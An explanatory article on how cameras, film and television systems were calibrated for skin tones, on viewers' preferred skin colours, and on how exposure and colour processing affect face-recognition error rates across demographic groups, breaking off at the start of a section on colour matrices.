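# Skin-tone calibration in photography and the accuracy of face recognition across demographic groups

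## How a face becomes a picture and then a match

Face recognition software computes how alike two pictures of faces are, so that someone can decide whether both show the same person. Phones use it to unlock, border gates use it to check passports, and police forces use it to search custody photographs. Its error rates differ between demographic groups, and some of that difference starts in the photograph, before any comparison. Makers of film, television equipment and digital cameras have long adjusted for skin, often tuning a whole system until faces looked right. A common claim is that film manufacturers did this even at the expense of neutral greys.

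If imaging engineers adjust a whole system to get skin right, should auditors hold face recognition to targets for particular groups? This is hard to answer because a "calibration target" can sit in three places between the face and the final decision. Identifying those places requires a little knowledge of photography and biometrics, the measurement of bodies to establish identity.

### Channels, exposure and white balance

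A digital camera's sensor is a grid of photodiodes, devices that turn light into electric charge. Photodiodes measure the amount of light but not its colour, so the maker puts a red, green or blue filter over each one. Software then estimates the two missing colours at every pixel from the neighbouring pixels, which gives three complete records of the scene, the red, green and blue channels (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021, *Mobile Computational Photography*). Film instead uses layers sensitive to different colours. The filters vary with the make and model of sensor and don't match the sensitivities of the human eye, so different cameras record different numbers for the same face, and software has to convert them to a standard colour scale.

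Exposure is the amount of light that reaches the sensor. Shutter time and the lens opening control it, and in dim conditions the camera also amplifies the signal, including its noise. With every sensor, too little light lets noise obscure the picture, while too much fills the photodiodes and turns all detail flat white, which photographers call clipping. Delbracio and colleagues report that a typical phone sensor records 1,024 steps of tone, compared with 4,096 to 16,384 for a larger camera.

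Light also has a colour. A household bulb gives out much more red than blue, so white paper under it sends the camera a reddish signal, though a person in the room still sees it as white. White balance corrects for this. *BurstGP* (2026), a paper on enhancing bursts of raw photographs, gives the usual formula, which multiplies each colour channel by its own gain and then cuts off values above the maximum.

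A grey card reflects red, green and blue light equally. Under a warm lamp, a camera might record it as 0.20 in red, 0.16 in green and 0.08 in blue, on a scale from 0 to 1. Multiplying these values by gains of 0.8, 1 and 2 brings all three to 0.16, so the card comes out grey. The same gains apply to everything else in the frame. A cheek recorded as 0.40, 0.20 and 0.07 becomes 0.32, 0.20 and 0.14, which is still reddish but no longer orange. Setting the gains so that grey comes out grey gives a *neutral balance*. A *flesh-tone balance* instead sets them so that the cheek looks right, even if the card doesn't come out grey.

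Most pictures contain no grey card, so the camera has to estimate the colour of the light from the scene. Even with a perfect grey reference, a camera maker would still have to choose a colour balance, because people don't always prefer the neutral one. For *Time-Aware Auto White Balance in Mobile Photography*, Afifi, Zhao and colleagues (2025) took 3,224 smartphone pictures and measured the light in each scene from the grey patches of a colour chart. An expert photographer then picked a more natural-looking balance for each scene. Twenty participants compared the two versions and chose the photographer's in 71.95% of trials. The scenes ranged from snow to coloured LEDs, so the result isn't specific to skin.

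### The tone curve

Near the end of the process, a tone curve converts the recorded light into the brightness values of the finished picture, usually lifting the darker tones. The textbook version raises each value to the power 1/2.2. A surface that reflects 11% of the light goes from 0.11 to 0.37, and one that reflects 29% goes from 0.29 to 0.57, so the ratio between them shrinks from about 2.6 to about 1.5. According to *Image color correction, enhancement, and editing* (2021), virtually no camera uses only the textbook version. Each has its own curve, and some vary it from one part of the picture to another.

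The three channels may also respond differently along parts of the curve, so a film can give clean highlights but greenish shadows. C. S. McCamy, H. Marcus and J. G. Davidson had this problem in mind when they designed the ColorChecker in 1976, a test chart of 24 colour patches that photographers still use. Their paper, reprinted in Munsell Color's *Solving Color Reproduction Issues in Photography, Printing & Television for 40 Years*, explains that the chart has both a light and a dark skin patch because the light one tests the upper part of the curve and the dark one tests the lower part. A system that renders light skin well may therefore still render dark skin poorly.

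### Measuring skin

Because colour values from a camera depend on the camera, researchers mostly describe skin itself using CIELAB, a colour scale that the International Commission on Illumination designed so that equal distances look like roughly equal differences. L\* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white. a\* runs from green to red, and b\* from blue to yellow. Hue is the angle whose tangent is b\*/a\*, and a larger angle means yellower, less pink skin.

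L\* follows perception and not physical light, and the distinction matters a good deal for cameras. Except for very dark surfaces, the share of light that a surface reflects is

Y = ((L\* + 16) / 116)³

so a moderate step in L\* can stand for a large step in light. Lu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Skin Colour Does Not Define Ethnicity*, analysed 14,532 skin measurements from eight self-identified groups. The L\*, a\* and b\* columns below give their group averages, and the last two columns follow from those averages by arithmetic.

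| Group | L\* | a\* | b\* | Light reflected | Hue angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 63.5 | 9.8 | 17.0 | 32% | 60° |
| Caucasian | 61.2 | 11.0 | 14.7 | 29% | 53° |
| Arabian | 60.2 | 10.9 | 17.9 | 28% | 59° |
| Chinese | 59.8 | 10.1 | 16.7 | 28% | 59° |
| Iraqi | 57.3 | 10.2 | 15.8 | 25% | 57° |
| Thai | 56.4 | 10.0 | 19.0 | 24% | 62° |
| Pakistani | 52.7 | 10.4 | 17.9 | 21% | 60° |
| African | 39.6 | 10.2 | 14.4 | 11% | 55° |

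The average hue stays within nine degrees, while the reflected light varies almost threefold. Caucasian and African skin, which many people imagine as the furthest apart, differ by less than two degrees in hue. A smaller study, *Measuring Human Skin Colour* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2015), found a similarly narrow range. It measured 188 people in four groups and found average hue angles between 53° and 60°, though only ten of the participants were African. In the other three groups, hue ranged from 45° to 69° depending on the part of the body, a much wider spread than between the group averages.

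Hue does vary slightly, though. In *Unifying the spectrum*, Bernat, Bromberg and colleagues (2026) looked only at foreheads and found that Caucasian skin differed in hue from the skin of other groups at a similar lightness. A scale that runs only from light to dark therefore misses some of the variation in skin tone.

Skin tone is also a poor guide to ethnicity. Lu and colleagues matched each measurement with the nearest one from another group. In the median comparison between groups, 89.4% of measurements had a match that most people couldn't tell apart from them. That figure probably overstates the overlap for faces, because the pooled data include palms, which are pale in nearly everyone. But skin tone also varies widely within each group, so an audit that sorts people by race doesn't also sort them by skin tone.

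### Why skin looks the way it does

Two pigments do most of the work. Melanin sits in the epidermis, the thin outer layer of skin, and haemoglobin, the red pigment of blood, sits in the dermis underneath. *Deep learning-based optical approach for skin analysis of melanin and hemoglobin distribution* uses a simple model in which light passes down through the epidermis, bounces back from the dermis, and passes up through the epidermis again:

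skin reflectance = (share of light the epidermis lets through)² × dermis reflectance

Light crosses the epidermis twice, and melanin absorbs some of it each time, so the fraction the epidermis lets through is squared. Suppose the dermis returns half of the light that reaches it. The skin then reflects 32% of the light if the epidermis lets 80% through, and 12.5% if it lets 50% through. Although the inputs are made up, these results are close to the top and bottom of the table.

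Melanosomes, the tiny grains that carry melanin, fill 1.3% to 6.3% of the epidermis in light skin and 18% to 43% in dark skin, according to *Effect of skin color and other skin properties*. Blood content has a narrower range, 2% to 7% in the model above.

Haemoglobin has absorption peaks in the green and yellow and absorbs very little red light, according to *Clinical and Biological Characterization of Skin Pigmentation Diversity*. *Deriving a set of representative optical coefficients from the literature* notes that melanin absorbs across the visible spectrum, more strongly towards the blue end. Both pigments leave red as the strongest of the three channels. Extra melanin therefore works rather like a brownish-grey filter over the same dermis, lowering all three channels without changing their order. Measurements by Bernat and colleagues fit this account, with lightness tracking a melanin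 index and redder hues tracking a blood index. McCamy, Marcus and Davidson had already concluded that the spectra of human skin "of all kinds" form one continuous series.

For a camera, the difference between light and dark skin is mainly a matter of exposure. If a phone sensor with 1,024 steps is set so that a pure white surface just fills the scale, skin at the Caucasian average lands about 300 steps up, and skin at the African average about 110. If the light is then halved, as might happen when someone stands with a window behind them, the darker face has only about 55 steps, and the noise remains.

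Photographers have long used the face to set exposure. *Color and Reflectance of Human Flesh* (1953) measured the skin of several people with different complexions and degrees of suntan to work out how to set exposure from a light-meter reading of the face. The right correction depends on how much light the face reflects, so no single constant works for everyone.

### From picture to score

Suppose a traveller steps up to an automated passport gate and its camera takes her picture. Most systems then go through much the same stages, which the US National Academies' review *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) describes in detail.

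A detector first looks for a face in the picture. If it finds one, the software straightens it, crops it and shrinks it to a small square, often 112 pixels on a side, which is too coarse to show pores or single hairs. Some systems also check for blur, a turned head, sunglasses or bad exposure, and can prompt the traveller to try again. Many phones detect the face and set focus and exposure for it, but nearly all security cameras record the scene regardless of where the faces are.

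A neural network then turns the small square into a *template*, a list of numbers. Its developers have trained it on labelled photographs of many people, from tens of thousands to tens of millions, so that the lists are similar for pictures of the same person and dissimilar for pictures of different people. The last component compares the traveller's template with the one from her passport photograph, typically by measuring the distance or angle between them, and produces a single number, the *similarity score*.

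Each developer uses its own scale for the score, which is not the probability that the two pictures show the same person. Grother, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the main public tests of these algorithms, gives an example with two photographs of John Lennon. One recent algorithm scored the pair at 6803.72 and another at 0.4118, and both scores were strong matches. An algorithm from 2014 failed to match them, with a score of 0.562.

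The system's owner picks a *threshold*, and a score above it counts as a match. A *false match* happens when pictures of two different people score above the threshold, and the *false match rate* is the share of different-person comparisons that produce one. A *false non-match* happens when two pictures of the same person score below the threshold, and the *false non-match rate* is the share of same-person comparisons that produce one. Many sources call these errors false positives and false negatives. With a given algorithm and given pictures, a higher threshold means fewer false matches and more false non-matches. Neither rate counts cases where the camera gets no usable picture or the detector misses the face.

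The two errors mostly have different causes. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists underexposure of dark skin and overexposure of fair skin among the things that raise false non-matches. The National Academies add that underexposure is the more common of the two, because dark skin reflects less light. False match rates differ between groups even when the pictures are excellent, so better lighting won't remove those differences. NIST attributes them to the algorithm, which can give systematically higher scores to pairs of strangers from one group than to pairs from another, for instance because its training data contained too few people from that group.

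### Verification and search

The passport gate performs *verification*, or one-to-one comparison, which checks whether the traveler is the person in the document. A *search*, or one-to-many comparison, checks whether a person appears anywhere in a database. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), the US government's Traveler Verification Service compares a live photograph with a collection of existing ones, so it runs a search despite its name.

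False matches are much harder to avoid when searching a large database. At a false match rate of one in 100,000, a gate that makes one comparison per traveller will seldom confuse two people. If the same algorithm, at the same threshold, compares a face with 12 million photographs one at a time, it will produce an expected 120 false matches per search. Owners of large databases therefore set the threshold higher and accept that the system will miss more of the people who are in the database.

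Criminal investigators often search without a threshold. Their software returns perhaps 50 of the most similar faces, whether or not the person is in the database, and a human reviewer decides whether any of them match. The National Academies calculate that if the reviewer has a 1% chance of wrongly accepting any one candidate, the chance of at least one mistake over 50 candidates is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. Other police searches use both a candidate list and a threshold. The UK's national measurement laboratory, NPL (2025), describes a system with one setting for the number of candidates and another for the threshold they must reach.

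### Three kinds of calibration target

A "calibration target" for a demographic group can mean any of three things. A *capture target* is an exposure or colour result that skin must reach when the camera takes the picture. A *group threshold* is a match threshold that the system's owner sets separately for one group. A *group error ceiling* is a single maximum error rate that a system must meet within every group, by whatever means its makers choose.

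## Balancing colour for grey, for real skin and for preferred skin

A capture target for skin colour depends on which colour counts as right, and engineers have worked towards at least three answers. A *neutral balance* renders grey accurately and accepts whatever skin colour results. *Measured skin colour* means that the skin in the picture matches what an instrument would record from the real face. *Preferred reproduction* renders skin the way viewers like best, which may differ from both.

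A system can sometimes balance colour for grey, real skin and preferred skin at once, but this isn't guaranteed. Colour balance has only three settings, one per channel. Once a photographer has used them to make a grey card grey, changing them to correct a face will tint the card.

According to a popular story that circulates online without a source, makers of film and television systems deliberately formulate the colour primaries so that they don't balance to a true neutral, in order to reproduce flesh more faithfully from the darkest tones to the brightest. The story combines a claim about what the makers did to grey with a claim about why they did it. It also treats as one job three that different people do at different times. A film manufacturer chooses the light sensitivities and dyes, a laboratory balances each print, and a television operator adjusts the cameras before a show. The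 evidence differs considerably between these jobs.

### What counts as a match

In practice, "measured skin colour" means a colorimetric match, one of six aims of colour reproduction that the colour scientist R. W. G. Hunt distinguished. *Preferred Skin Colour Reproduction* (Zeng, 2011), a doctoral thesis by an employee of the printer maker Hewlett-Packard (HP), sets out all six. The strictest is spectral reproduction, in which the picture sends the eye the same light as the original at every wavelength, which a three-channel display can't do. Colorimetric reproduction requires only that the picture and the original have the same colour to a standard observer, relative to the white in each, even if the mix of wavelengths differs. Colour scientists call this a *metameric match*.

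Exact reproduction also requires equal absolute brightness, while equivalent and corresponding reproduction adjust the colours for the viewing conditions so that the picture looks like the original. Only preferred reproduction deliberately departs from the original's appearance, to please the viewer.

Even a colorimetric match depends on the light, so the measured colour of a face applies only under a stated light. *Color and Reflectance of Human Flesh* reports measurements of many phases of daylight and of its subjects' skin, and calculates how the colour of a face shifts as the daylight changes.

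### Choosing sensitivities and dyes

A television's primaries are the red, green and blue lights of its screen. Colour film uses cyan, magenta and yellow dyes, each of which removes mostly one of those colours from white light. In both systems, whether grey comes out grey depends on the amounts of the primaries as well as on the primaries themselves. An engineer can turn down a screen's red until white stops looking pink, without changing the colour of the red itself. The idea of primaries that "don't balance" is therefore odd. A film manufacturer could, however, design the three layers so that a grey object leaves too much of one dye in the picture.

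The established rule was instead to balance film for grey. *Effects of Color Temperature* (1950), an article in the journal of the Society of Motion Picture Engineers, restates two old conditions for a balanced film. A grey object photographed through the three colour filters must darken all three negatives equally, and equal darkening of the negatives must produce a neutral grey in the finished positive. Equal amounts of silver don't always yield equal amounts of dye, so the article loosens "equal" to "correctly balanced" but keeps grey as the test. It also notes that the American film manufacturers Kodak and Ansco had released very little about how they balanced their products.

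Later publications give grey a prominent place. *Designing scan only camera origination films* lists "grayscale neutrality" among the aims of traditional film design, alongside contrast and detail in the shadows and highlights. In a 2005 data sheet for a daylight camera film, Kodak advertised good "flesh-to-neutral reproduction", which suggests that the designers tried to get skin and grey right together. In another sheet, for photographic paper, Kodak promised smoother flesh "from highlights to shadows". This resembles the popular story a little, but the same sheet also promised excellent colour accuracy. Fuji's advertising was similar. The photographers' society SWPP quotes a 1994 catalogue that offered "natural skin tones with subtle shades". Sales literature can't establish how any company formulated its dyes, however.

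Films did get colours wrong, and the Kodak scientist MacAdam gave an explanation unrelated to skin. In *Color Science and Color Photography* (1967), he argued that a film's three layers should match the eye's colour sensitivities, a principle he traced to the physicist James Clerk Maxwell. By this rule, the red layer should respond most strongly between 599 and 607 nanometres. In a typical film of the time, it peaked at 655, deep in the red, where many flowers reflect a lot of light but the eye responds only weakly. Bluish flowers therefore came out reddish, while an experimental film closer to Maxwell's rule reproduced them correctly.

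MacAdam blamed decades of development led by chemistry and mistaken teaching about what a film's sensitivities should be. He was writing about flowers, so the fact that he didn't mention faces doesn't prove much. But his example shows how a film can get colours wrong even if nobody chose to make them less accurate for the sake of better skin.

Kodak's inventors treated inaccurate colour as a general property of film. Giorgianni, Mittelstaedt and colleagues (1997), in the patent *Method for producing an electronic image from a photographic element*, state that photographic colours generally don't match the originals colorimetrically. They separate recording errors, which depend on the film's sensitivities, from reproduction errors. Their film's sensitivities keep the average error over a specified set of test colours at or below 3.1 CIELAB units, a different goal from getting one special colour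 right. Buitano and Link, in *Photographic elements for colorimetrically accurate recording intended for scanning*, instead broadened the green layer's sensitivity and moved it towards shorter wavelengths. Both films were designed to be scanned into electronic images.

None of this supports the claim that manufacturers deliberately used off-neutral primaries, and most of it suggests they didn't. Some individual product may have worked that way, since manufacturers left much of their balancing procedure undisclosed. But the claim needs a source if it is presented as general practice.

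### Balancing a print

A film laboratory can still change the colour balance when it makes a print, by altering the light that exposes the print. Kodak's control picture for its colour negative film gives the laboratory references for both grey and skin. It has a black patch, a white patch and six greys, which reflect from 79% down to 3.1% of the light, and a model with fair Caucasian skin and minimal make-up. Kodak meant the grey scale for judging the picture by eye, not for measurement.

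By 1970, the choice between a true grey and a pleasing picture mattered in practice, because international standards groups had received a proposal to define the balance of films for television by a metameric match to a grey object. Sceptics replied that, in photographic experience, an exactly neutral print isn't the most pleasing one.

Zwick and Brothers (1970) tested this in *Neutral Color Balance of Films for Color Television*. They printed several scenes on Eastman Color film, each in various colour balances, and had observers compare the prints of each scene in pairs. They used a separate, matching picture to determine how each print rendered grey.

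The answer depended on the colour temperature of the projection light, which is measured in kelvins (K) and runs from orange at the low end to bluish at the high end. At 3600 K, a fairly warm light, observers preferred prints in which grey was colder than the original, shifted towards cyan. At 5700 K, which is close to daylight, they preferred prints with a true grey, whether or not there was other light in the room.

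A likely reason is that eyes adapt only partly to the colour of the prevailing light. According to Kodak's *Exploring The Color Image* (1996), there is "no absolute standard for white". A household bulb looks yellow in a room full of daylight, and a weak one still looks slightly yellow at night. Under a warm projector, a colder print would cancel some of the warmth that the eye hasn't adapted to.

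This result fits poorly with the popular story. When viewers preferred a balance other than neutral, they chose one closer to cyan, which reduces the red in faces and everything else. When the light was close to daylight, they wanted grey to look grey. Zwick and Brothers concluded that a grey match could define the balance of the Eastman Color system. But they tested only that system and asked about whole pictures, so their result doesn't show that viewers wanted skin reproduced at its measured colour.

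### Trimming a camera

*Television Reproduction of Face Tones* (1971), by Harrop, a video operations supervisor at the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation, describes how studio crews balanced their cameras. They always started with a camera aligned to a grey scale. But all makes of camera had colour errors, and even cameras of the same model differed. One typical camera made face tones too red and gave them only about 63% of the correct brightness. The operator picked one camera as the standard, sometimes corrected it slightly to suit his or her idea of a good face, and then matched the others to it.

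Harrop wrote that face tones "set the color balance for the whole scene". Colour film timers, the technicians who balance prints, used faces as a reference, and viewers at home adjusted their sets until skin looked right to them. For sports and documentaries, according to Harrop's first-hand account, crews knowingly balanced the picture for grass or sky instead, "perhaps to the detriment of face tones". Harrop gives no measurement of how far the greys moved when the picture was balanced for faces, so "slightly" is the only indication of the size of the correction.

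Cameras that match on grey can still differ on faces. If one camera's red filter sits a little too far along the spectrum, it still collects a similar share of light from a grey card, and the channel gains correct the rest. But skin's reflectance climbs steeply between green and red because of haemoglobin, so a small shift of the filter along that slope changes the reading.

*Television Flesh Colour* calls this relationship critical. Cosmetics have a similar slope at slightly different wavelengths, which makes them even more sensitive to camera errors than bare skin. To reduce these errors, the paper proposes lining up the cameras on a synthetic flesh colour using a vectorscope, which displays hue and saturation as the position of a dot.

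The BBC used a printed face as a colour reference for its cameras. *BBC Test Card No. 61 (Flesh Tone Reference)* (Taylor and Lent, 1978) explains that operators normally corrected mismatches between cameras of the same type by looking at a flesh tone, but every existing reference had some disadvantage. The new card reproduced a live model's face by offset lithography, a printing process that could keep many copies uniform. Its designers also took care to limit surface reflections, which would have changed the colour reaching the camera.

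A card like this is useful mainly for consistency. Harrop observed that viewers accept a variety of face tones once they have adjusted, but find a sudden change annoying, so the newsreader's skin mustn't change colour at every cut. Matching the cameras to each other prevents this, but doesn't make them accurate. If the standard camera renders skin too red, the cameras matched to it will too.

### The skin that viewers prefer

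So operators did adjust for faces. There is much less evidence for the popular story's other claim, that they did so to reproduce skin faithfully. Experiments since the 1950s have mostly found that viewers prefer skin in a colour other than its measured one.

In *Quality of Color Reproduction* (1951), MacAdam expected that researchers would have to find the best reproduction separately for each process, by varying the production controls, measuring the results and asking people to judge them. Zeng recounts that, for skin, MacAdam made a series of prints of one young Caucasian woman, varying the colour balance from reddish or yellowish to bluish and from green to pink. Judges accepted or rejected each print on its colour balance alone, and 83% accepted the most popular one.

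He measured her forehead on a scale in which x is roughly the share of red in a colour, y the share of green, and the remainder the share of blue. In the favourite print x was 0.434 and y was 0.396, while her real forehead measured 0.437 and 0.384. The favourite had more green and less blue, so it was noticeably yellower than her real skin.

MacAdam had changed the colour balance of the whole print, so his judges might have been reacting to something other than the skin. In 1962 C. J. Bartleson and C. P. Bray changed only the skin colour. They made 19 prints with the same overall balance and had 11 experienced observers rank them. The preferred flesh colour was 0.436 and 0.392, almost the same as MacAdam's. His judges had apparently been responding to the skin too, although both studies used Caucasian faces and Kodak prints.

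Memory seems to explain much of this preference. Bartleson had earlier asked 50 people to pick the colour of flesh from 931 colour patches, with no face to look at, and on average they chose a colour yellower than real skin. The preferred prints clustered around this remembered colour. For blue sky and green grass, however, Bartleson and Bray found that people preferred colours closer to the real ones than to the remembered ones. People looking at a photograph rarely have the sitter beside them, and Harrop made the same point about television audiences, who can't see the original scene and have to judge a face against their memory of similar faces.

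The skin colour viewers prefer also depends on the medium. MacAdam (1954), in *Reproduction of Colors in Outdoor Scenes*, found that viewers seemed to prefer the exact colour of skin in transparencies, which are viewed with light shining through them. New data confirmed that they did not prefer it in paper prints. But viewers also tolerated much larger colour errors in transparencies, which makes the best colour hard to determine exactly.

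Hunt, I. T. Pitt and L. M. Winter returned to the question in 1974, suspecting that older materials had biased the results because they couldn't produce very vivid colours. They used pictures in which one area could change colour while the rest stayed constant. Zeng reports that for prints, viewers preferred Caucasian skin slightly yellower than average real skin but no more vivid. For slides, they preferred considerably more orange colours, because their eyes had adapted to the light of the tungsten-halogen projector. The slide result needn't contradict MacAdam, or Zwick and Brothers, since a colour measured on the screen includes the colour of the lamp.

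The early studies therefore agree fairly well that people like Caucasian skin in prints to look a little yellower than it is, but they disagree about how saturated it should be. In a 1959 experiment by Sanders, observers looked at real faces under adjustable coloured lights and wanted them more saturated than they were.

### Other skins and other viewers

Later researchers tested a wider range of faces, and their results varied. In 1997 Yano and Hashimoto asked 21 Japanese women to judge three Japanese models under 40 colours of light. The women preferred a complexion slightly more saturated and slightly redder than the real one, so the shift towards yellow isn't universal. In 2006 Topfer and colleagues had viewers rank photographic prints and reported that people in India and China preferred redder and less saturated skin than the rendering preferred for Caucasian skin. Kuang and colleagues,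 however, found no significant cultural difference in 2005 among 48 Caucasian, Asian, Indian and African American observers.

Zeng and Luo (2011), in *Preferred Skin Colours of Africans, Caucasians, and Orientals*, tried to separate what people prefer for skin like their own from what they prefer for everyone else's, which such studies can conflate. According to the thesis, Zeng took one photograph each of an African, a Caucasian and an East Asian face, and made nine versions of each by shifting the a\* and b\* values of the skin. The 16 African, 18 Caucasian and 21 East Asian observers each compared all 36 possible pairs for every photograph, on a monitor in a dark room.

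The table below shows the skin colour each group preferred for its own skin, beside the averages that Lu and colleagues measured on real skin. It uses the Chinese average for East Asian skin because 19 of the 21 East Asian observers were Chinese. Chroma is the distance from grey, √(a\*² + b\*²), so a higher number means a more vivid colour.

| Skin | Measured a\*, b\* | Measured chroma | Preferred a\*, b\* | Preferred chroma |
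|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 10.2, 14.4 | 17.6 | 21.4, 24.1 | 32.2 |
| Caucasian | 11.0, 14.7 | 18.4 | 21.2, 24.8 | 32.6 |
| East Asian | 10.1, 16.7 | 19.5 | 19.9, 22.8 | 30.3 |

All three groups preferred skin more than one and a half times as vivid as the measured average. They also seem to want much the same skin colour in pictures, since their preferred colours are at most 2.4 units from each other on the a\*, b\* plane but 11 to 15 units from the measured ones.

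The comparison is rough, because the measured averages come from a different study and include parts of the body other than the face. Zeng compared the preferences with other collections of skin measurements and also found that people preferred more vivid skin. The shift in hue is less certain, because its direction appears to depend on which measurements represent real skin. The preferred Caucasian colour was slightly yellower than real skin in those collections, but it is slightly redder than the averages in the table.

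A difference of more than ten units in chroma is harder to explain away, though not every experiment finds one. The work of Hunt and his colleagues is one exception, and a 1994 study of printed portraits by Sanger and colleagues is another. The five Japanese observers in Sanger's study preferred all three types of skin *less* vivid than Zeng's figures for real skin.

The differences between groups in Zeng's experiment were small but statistically significant. East Asian observers preferred slightly less vivid skin on all three faces. African observers disagreed the most among themselves, and they preferred the Caucasian and East Asian faces more vivid than Caucasian and East Asian observers did. Caucasian observers liked the most vivid versions of the African face. These versions were at the edge of the available range, so Zeng couldn't calculate these observers' real preference.

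With only one photograph per group, a quirk of the sitter or the lighting could be mistaken for a group preference. In an earlier experiment in the thesis, 19 observers, most of them Caucasian, judged 12 photographs. The preferred colour for a single photograph differed by as much as 6 units from the average for all 12, more than twice the largest gap between the groups.

Zeng's experiments also did not adjust lightness, which varies most between light and dark skin. In *Preferred skin reproduction centres for different skin groups*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2020) shifted the skin in ten photographs of Caucasian, East Asian, South Asian and African faces towards 49 target colours that varied in lightness as well as in a\* and b\*. Thirty Caucasian, thirty East Asian and thirty South Asian observers judged the results on mobile displays in a darkened room.

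The three groups of observers largely agreed on the colours they preferred. They wanted very similar hue and vividness for all four types of skin, but different levels of lightness. No African observers took part, so a phone maker can't learn from the study how light or dark African viewers would like their own faces to be.

### Faithful or flattering

Only a fairly modest version of the popular story holds up. Television crews balanced colour on grey first and then judged the result by faces, sometimes making a slight correction that could leave the greys less neutral. This habit among operators doesn't show that anyone built an off-neutral balance into the primaries.

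The story's word "faithfully" is harder to defend, because the people who made these adjustments often had other aims. Harrop openly described a "show business" side to television, which made people "larger than life" and purposely drew attention to their skin. Kodak advertises its Verita 200D film as having "beautiful and warm skin tones" and higher colour saturation than another of its films. Zeng reports that manufacturers have built different preferred renderings for different parts of the world into many consumer printers and photo-laboratory machines, and Zeng and Luo intended their results for the same purpose. Any of these products could accurately be labelled "calibrated for skin", but the label wouldn't show whether the target was the customer's actual skin colour or one the customer would prefer to see.

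Viewers apparently distinguish what looks natural from what they prefer. In a 2006 video study by Koh and colleagues, which Zeng describes, the versions people rated highest for preference were more vivid than those they rated most natural.

Digital processing has also removed much of the reason to sacrifice grey, because software can change skin without touching the channel balance of the whole picture. Zeng's method finds pixels whose colour falls within the usual range for skin and moves them towards a preferred colour, leaving a grey card in the same picture unchanged. Software that selects pixels only by colour will also change other skin-coloured things, such as a flesh-coloured wall, and in one of Zeng's experiments yellowish teeth became yellower.

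Moving everyone's skin towards one preferred colour also makes their skin tones more alike. Yano and Hashimoto found that the preferred complexions of their three models were more alike than the models' real ones, so software that aims for such a preference will shrink the real differences. The resulting picture may be a good portrait, but it is unreliable for measuring skin tone.

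## What favouring one skin tone costs other colours: a worked example

Software that recolours only the skin starts from a picture whose colours the camera has already corrected as a whole. In that earlier step, skin has to compete with everything else in the frame. A digital camera converts its raw channels to standard colours with a *matrix*, a grid of nine numbers that makes each finished channel a mixture of all three raw ones. One row of it might be:

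new red = 1.6 × red − 0.5 × green − 0.1 × blue

White balance adjusts each colour channel by only one number, so a full matrix can correct much more. Cheng (2015) gives an example with a 24-patch colour chart, measuring each error as the angle between the rendered colour and the correct one. The average error was 22.29° before correction and 2.94° with white-balance gains that made the grey patches grey. A full matrix reduced it to 0.77°.

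### Why no matrix is right for everything

A matrix can give exact colours for every surface only if the camera meets the *Luther condition*, which requires each of the camera's three sensitivity curves to be a fixed mixture of the eye's three curves. The matrix then undoes the mixing. MacAdam's rule for the layers of a film is based on the same principle.

When a camera fails the condition, two surfaces that reflect different mixtures of wavelengths can produce the same three raw numbers, even though a person sees two different colours. No correction can then be right for both, because it has the same numbers to work from in each case. *Designing Color Filters that Make Cameras More Colorimetric* (2020) gives the proof, which covers any formula, not just a matrix.

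*Color conversion matrices in digital cameras* (Rowlands, 2020) explains that camera makers miss the condition partly by choice. The eye's red and green curves overlap heavily. A camera that copied them would need a matrix with large subtractions to separate the channels, and subtracting one channel from another doesn't subtract its noise. In the row above, a grey surface keeps its value, because 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 1. But if the raw channels are equally noisy, the noise grows by a factor of √(1.6² + 0.5² + 0.1²), or about 1.7. Makers therefore choose filters that overlap less and accept small colour errors to reduce noise.

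The errors are usually small because real surfaces reflect light smoothly across the spectrum, which rules out the worst cases. Finlayson and Drew (1997), in *Constrained least-squares regression in color spaces*, simulated a scanner reading 462 paint samples. With the best matrix, the average error was 2.10 CIELAB units, but the largest was 11.50. They put a just noticeable difference at 2 or 3 units.

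A patch of paint can also match skin to the eye but not to the camera. When the designers of the ColorChecker photographed real skin beside their patches on six slide films, the two came out very nearly alike. But under a cool-white fluorescent lamp, real light skin looked slightly greener than its patch, according to their paper on Munsell Color's site. Wueller, Parulski and Hofmann-Sievert report in *ISO TC42 process for the selection of representative skin tones* that the dark skin patch on a later version of the chart seems to imitate only the colour of skin, while the original also imitated its spectrum. A matrix that is perfect for the newer patch could therefore be slightly wrong for a face of the same colour.

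### Deciding which errors to accept

Since some error is unavoidable, an engineer has to decide where to put it. The usual method is to photograph a chart and find the matrix M that minimises

Σ wᵢ ‖xᵢ − M rᵢ‖²

Here rᵢ holds the three raw readings for patch i and xᵢ its three correct values, so the expression adds up the squared errors over all the patches. The weight wᵢ says how much patch i counts. If R and X hold all the readings and all the correct values as columns, and W is a diagonal matrix of the weights, the solution is

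M = XWRᵀ(RWRᵀ)⁻¹

With equal weights, this reduces to the formula Rowlands gives. Weighting a skin patch tenfold has the same effect as putting ten copies of it on the chart.

Raspberry Pi's *ctt_ccm.py* (2019), part of a tool for tuning the company's small cameras, lets users make this choice themselves. They can pick which patches count and enter a patch twice to double its influence. In the file's notes, the programmers suggest this for better reds and don't mention skin. By default all 24 patches count equally, because that gave the most accurate and vivid colours across the cameras they tried.

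Plain least squares may leave white slightly tinted, so engineers often add the condition

M r(white) = x(white)

which makes white exact. Greys then come out neutral too, since they are dimmer versions of white. After white balance, the condition means that each row of the matrix must add up to 1, as the example row does. This uses up three of the nine numbers and leaves six free.

In Finlayson and Drew's simulation, keeping white exact removed an error of 1.41 units in white and raised the average error over all the samples only from 2.10 to 2.37. The share of samples with an error below 3 units rose from 77% to 84%. According to Marguier, Hubel and colleagues combined this condition with a weighted fit in 1997.

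Finlayson and Drew's method can reproduce any one surface exactly in place of white, or two surfaces at once. An engineer could therefore make both white and one particular skin colour exact, which three channel gains generally can't do. That would leave only three of the nine numbers to adjust for foliage, sky, clothes and every other skin colour, so those would be reproduced less accurately.

The best matrix also depends on the light. Covering colour temperatures from 2,000 to 14,000 K in one-degree steps would take about 12,000 matrices, so many phones store two and blend them, as Rowlands describes. *Beyond CCT* (2026) instead computes a new matrix for every shot. It estimates the spectrum of the light from the camera's white balance and a light sensor, calculates how the 24 patches would look under that light, and fits the matrix to the results. This reduces the error from changing light,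 but someone still has to decide how much weight to give each patch.

### One channel and three patches

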